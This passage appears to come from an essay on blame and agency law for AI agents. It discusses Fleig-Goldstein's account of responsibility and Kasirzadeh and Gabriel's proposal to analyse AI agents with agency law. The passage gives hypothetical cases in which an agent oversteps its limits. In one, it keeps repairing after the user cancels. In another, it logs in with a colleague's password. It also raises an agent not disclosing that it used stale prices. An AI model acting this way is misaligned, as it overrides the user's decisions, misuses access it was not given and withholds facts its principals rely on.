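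Fleig-Goldstein would decide whether to hold a system responsible by asking which of its limits caused the failure. A driver who misses a speed-limit sign because another car is overtaking dangerously is excused. A driver who misses it because of stress at work deserves a ticket but can keep the licence. Repeated drunk driving shows that the driver isn't competent to drive. AI systems have unfamiliar limits, so people would have to decide how to classify them. An agent that continues a repair after the user cancels it might be excused if its scaffold deleted the cancellation message. If the agent makes the same mistake after several corrections, Fleig-Goldstein would doubt that it is competent enough to be blamed at all.

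In law, "agency" often refers to a relationship in which one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, as a lawyer does for a client. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that agency law could help people analyse AI agents. Its principles cover what an agent must disclose, how far its authority extends, what loyalty it owes and when it may delegate. Using these principles for analysis doesn't imply that a court would treat an AI system as a legal agent, or as a person with its own rights and liabilities.

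Secondary goals raise practical questions under each of these principles. When a user asks for a report, does the agent's authority extend to repairing the collector, or to handing the repair to a second agent? Must it disclose that it used last month's prices? If it logs in with a colleague's password, a court might have to decide whether the user, the developer or the company running the agent is liable. The court could do so without deciding whether the agent did anything morally wrong, and the people involved would still have their legal duties even if the agent were morally blameless.
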